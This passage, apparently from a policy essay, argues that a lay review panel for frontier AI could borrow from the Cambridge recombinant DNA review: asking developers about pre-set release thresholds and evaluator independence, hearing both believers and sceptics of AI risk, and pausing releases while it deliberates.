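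Even without seeing secret material, a panel could ask what test result would have stopped a release, and whether the company had written this down before testing. It could also ask who paid the evaluators and whether they were free to publish unfavorable results. Panel members would not need to know any biology or computer science to ask these questions, and an evasive answer would be informative.

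The panel would also need experts who disagree, as Cambridge had. AI has plenty of them, but not all know the relevant subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many skilled machine learning researchers had little exposure to core ideas in AI safety. A sceptic might reply that people who believe in the danger chose which ideas counted as core. The panel should hear from both believers and sceptics. It should also hear from people who test models or run laboratories, whose evidence may matter more, as the infection specialists' did in Cambridge.

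The timing of the Cambridge review may be the hardest part to copy. The city council stopped the research for six months while the board worked, so the board could give its advice before the experiments began. Without a similar pause, a panel on frontier AI could spend five months assessing a model, and its developer could release or replace it before the panel finished.
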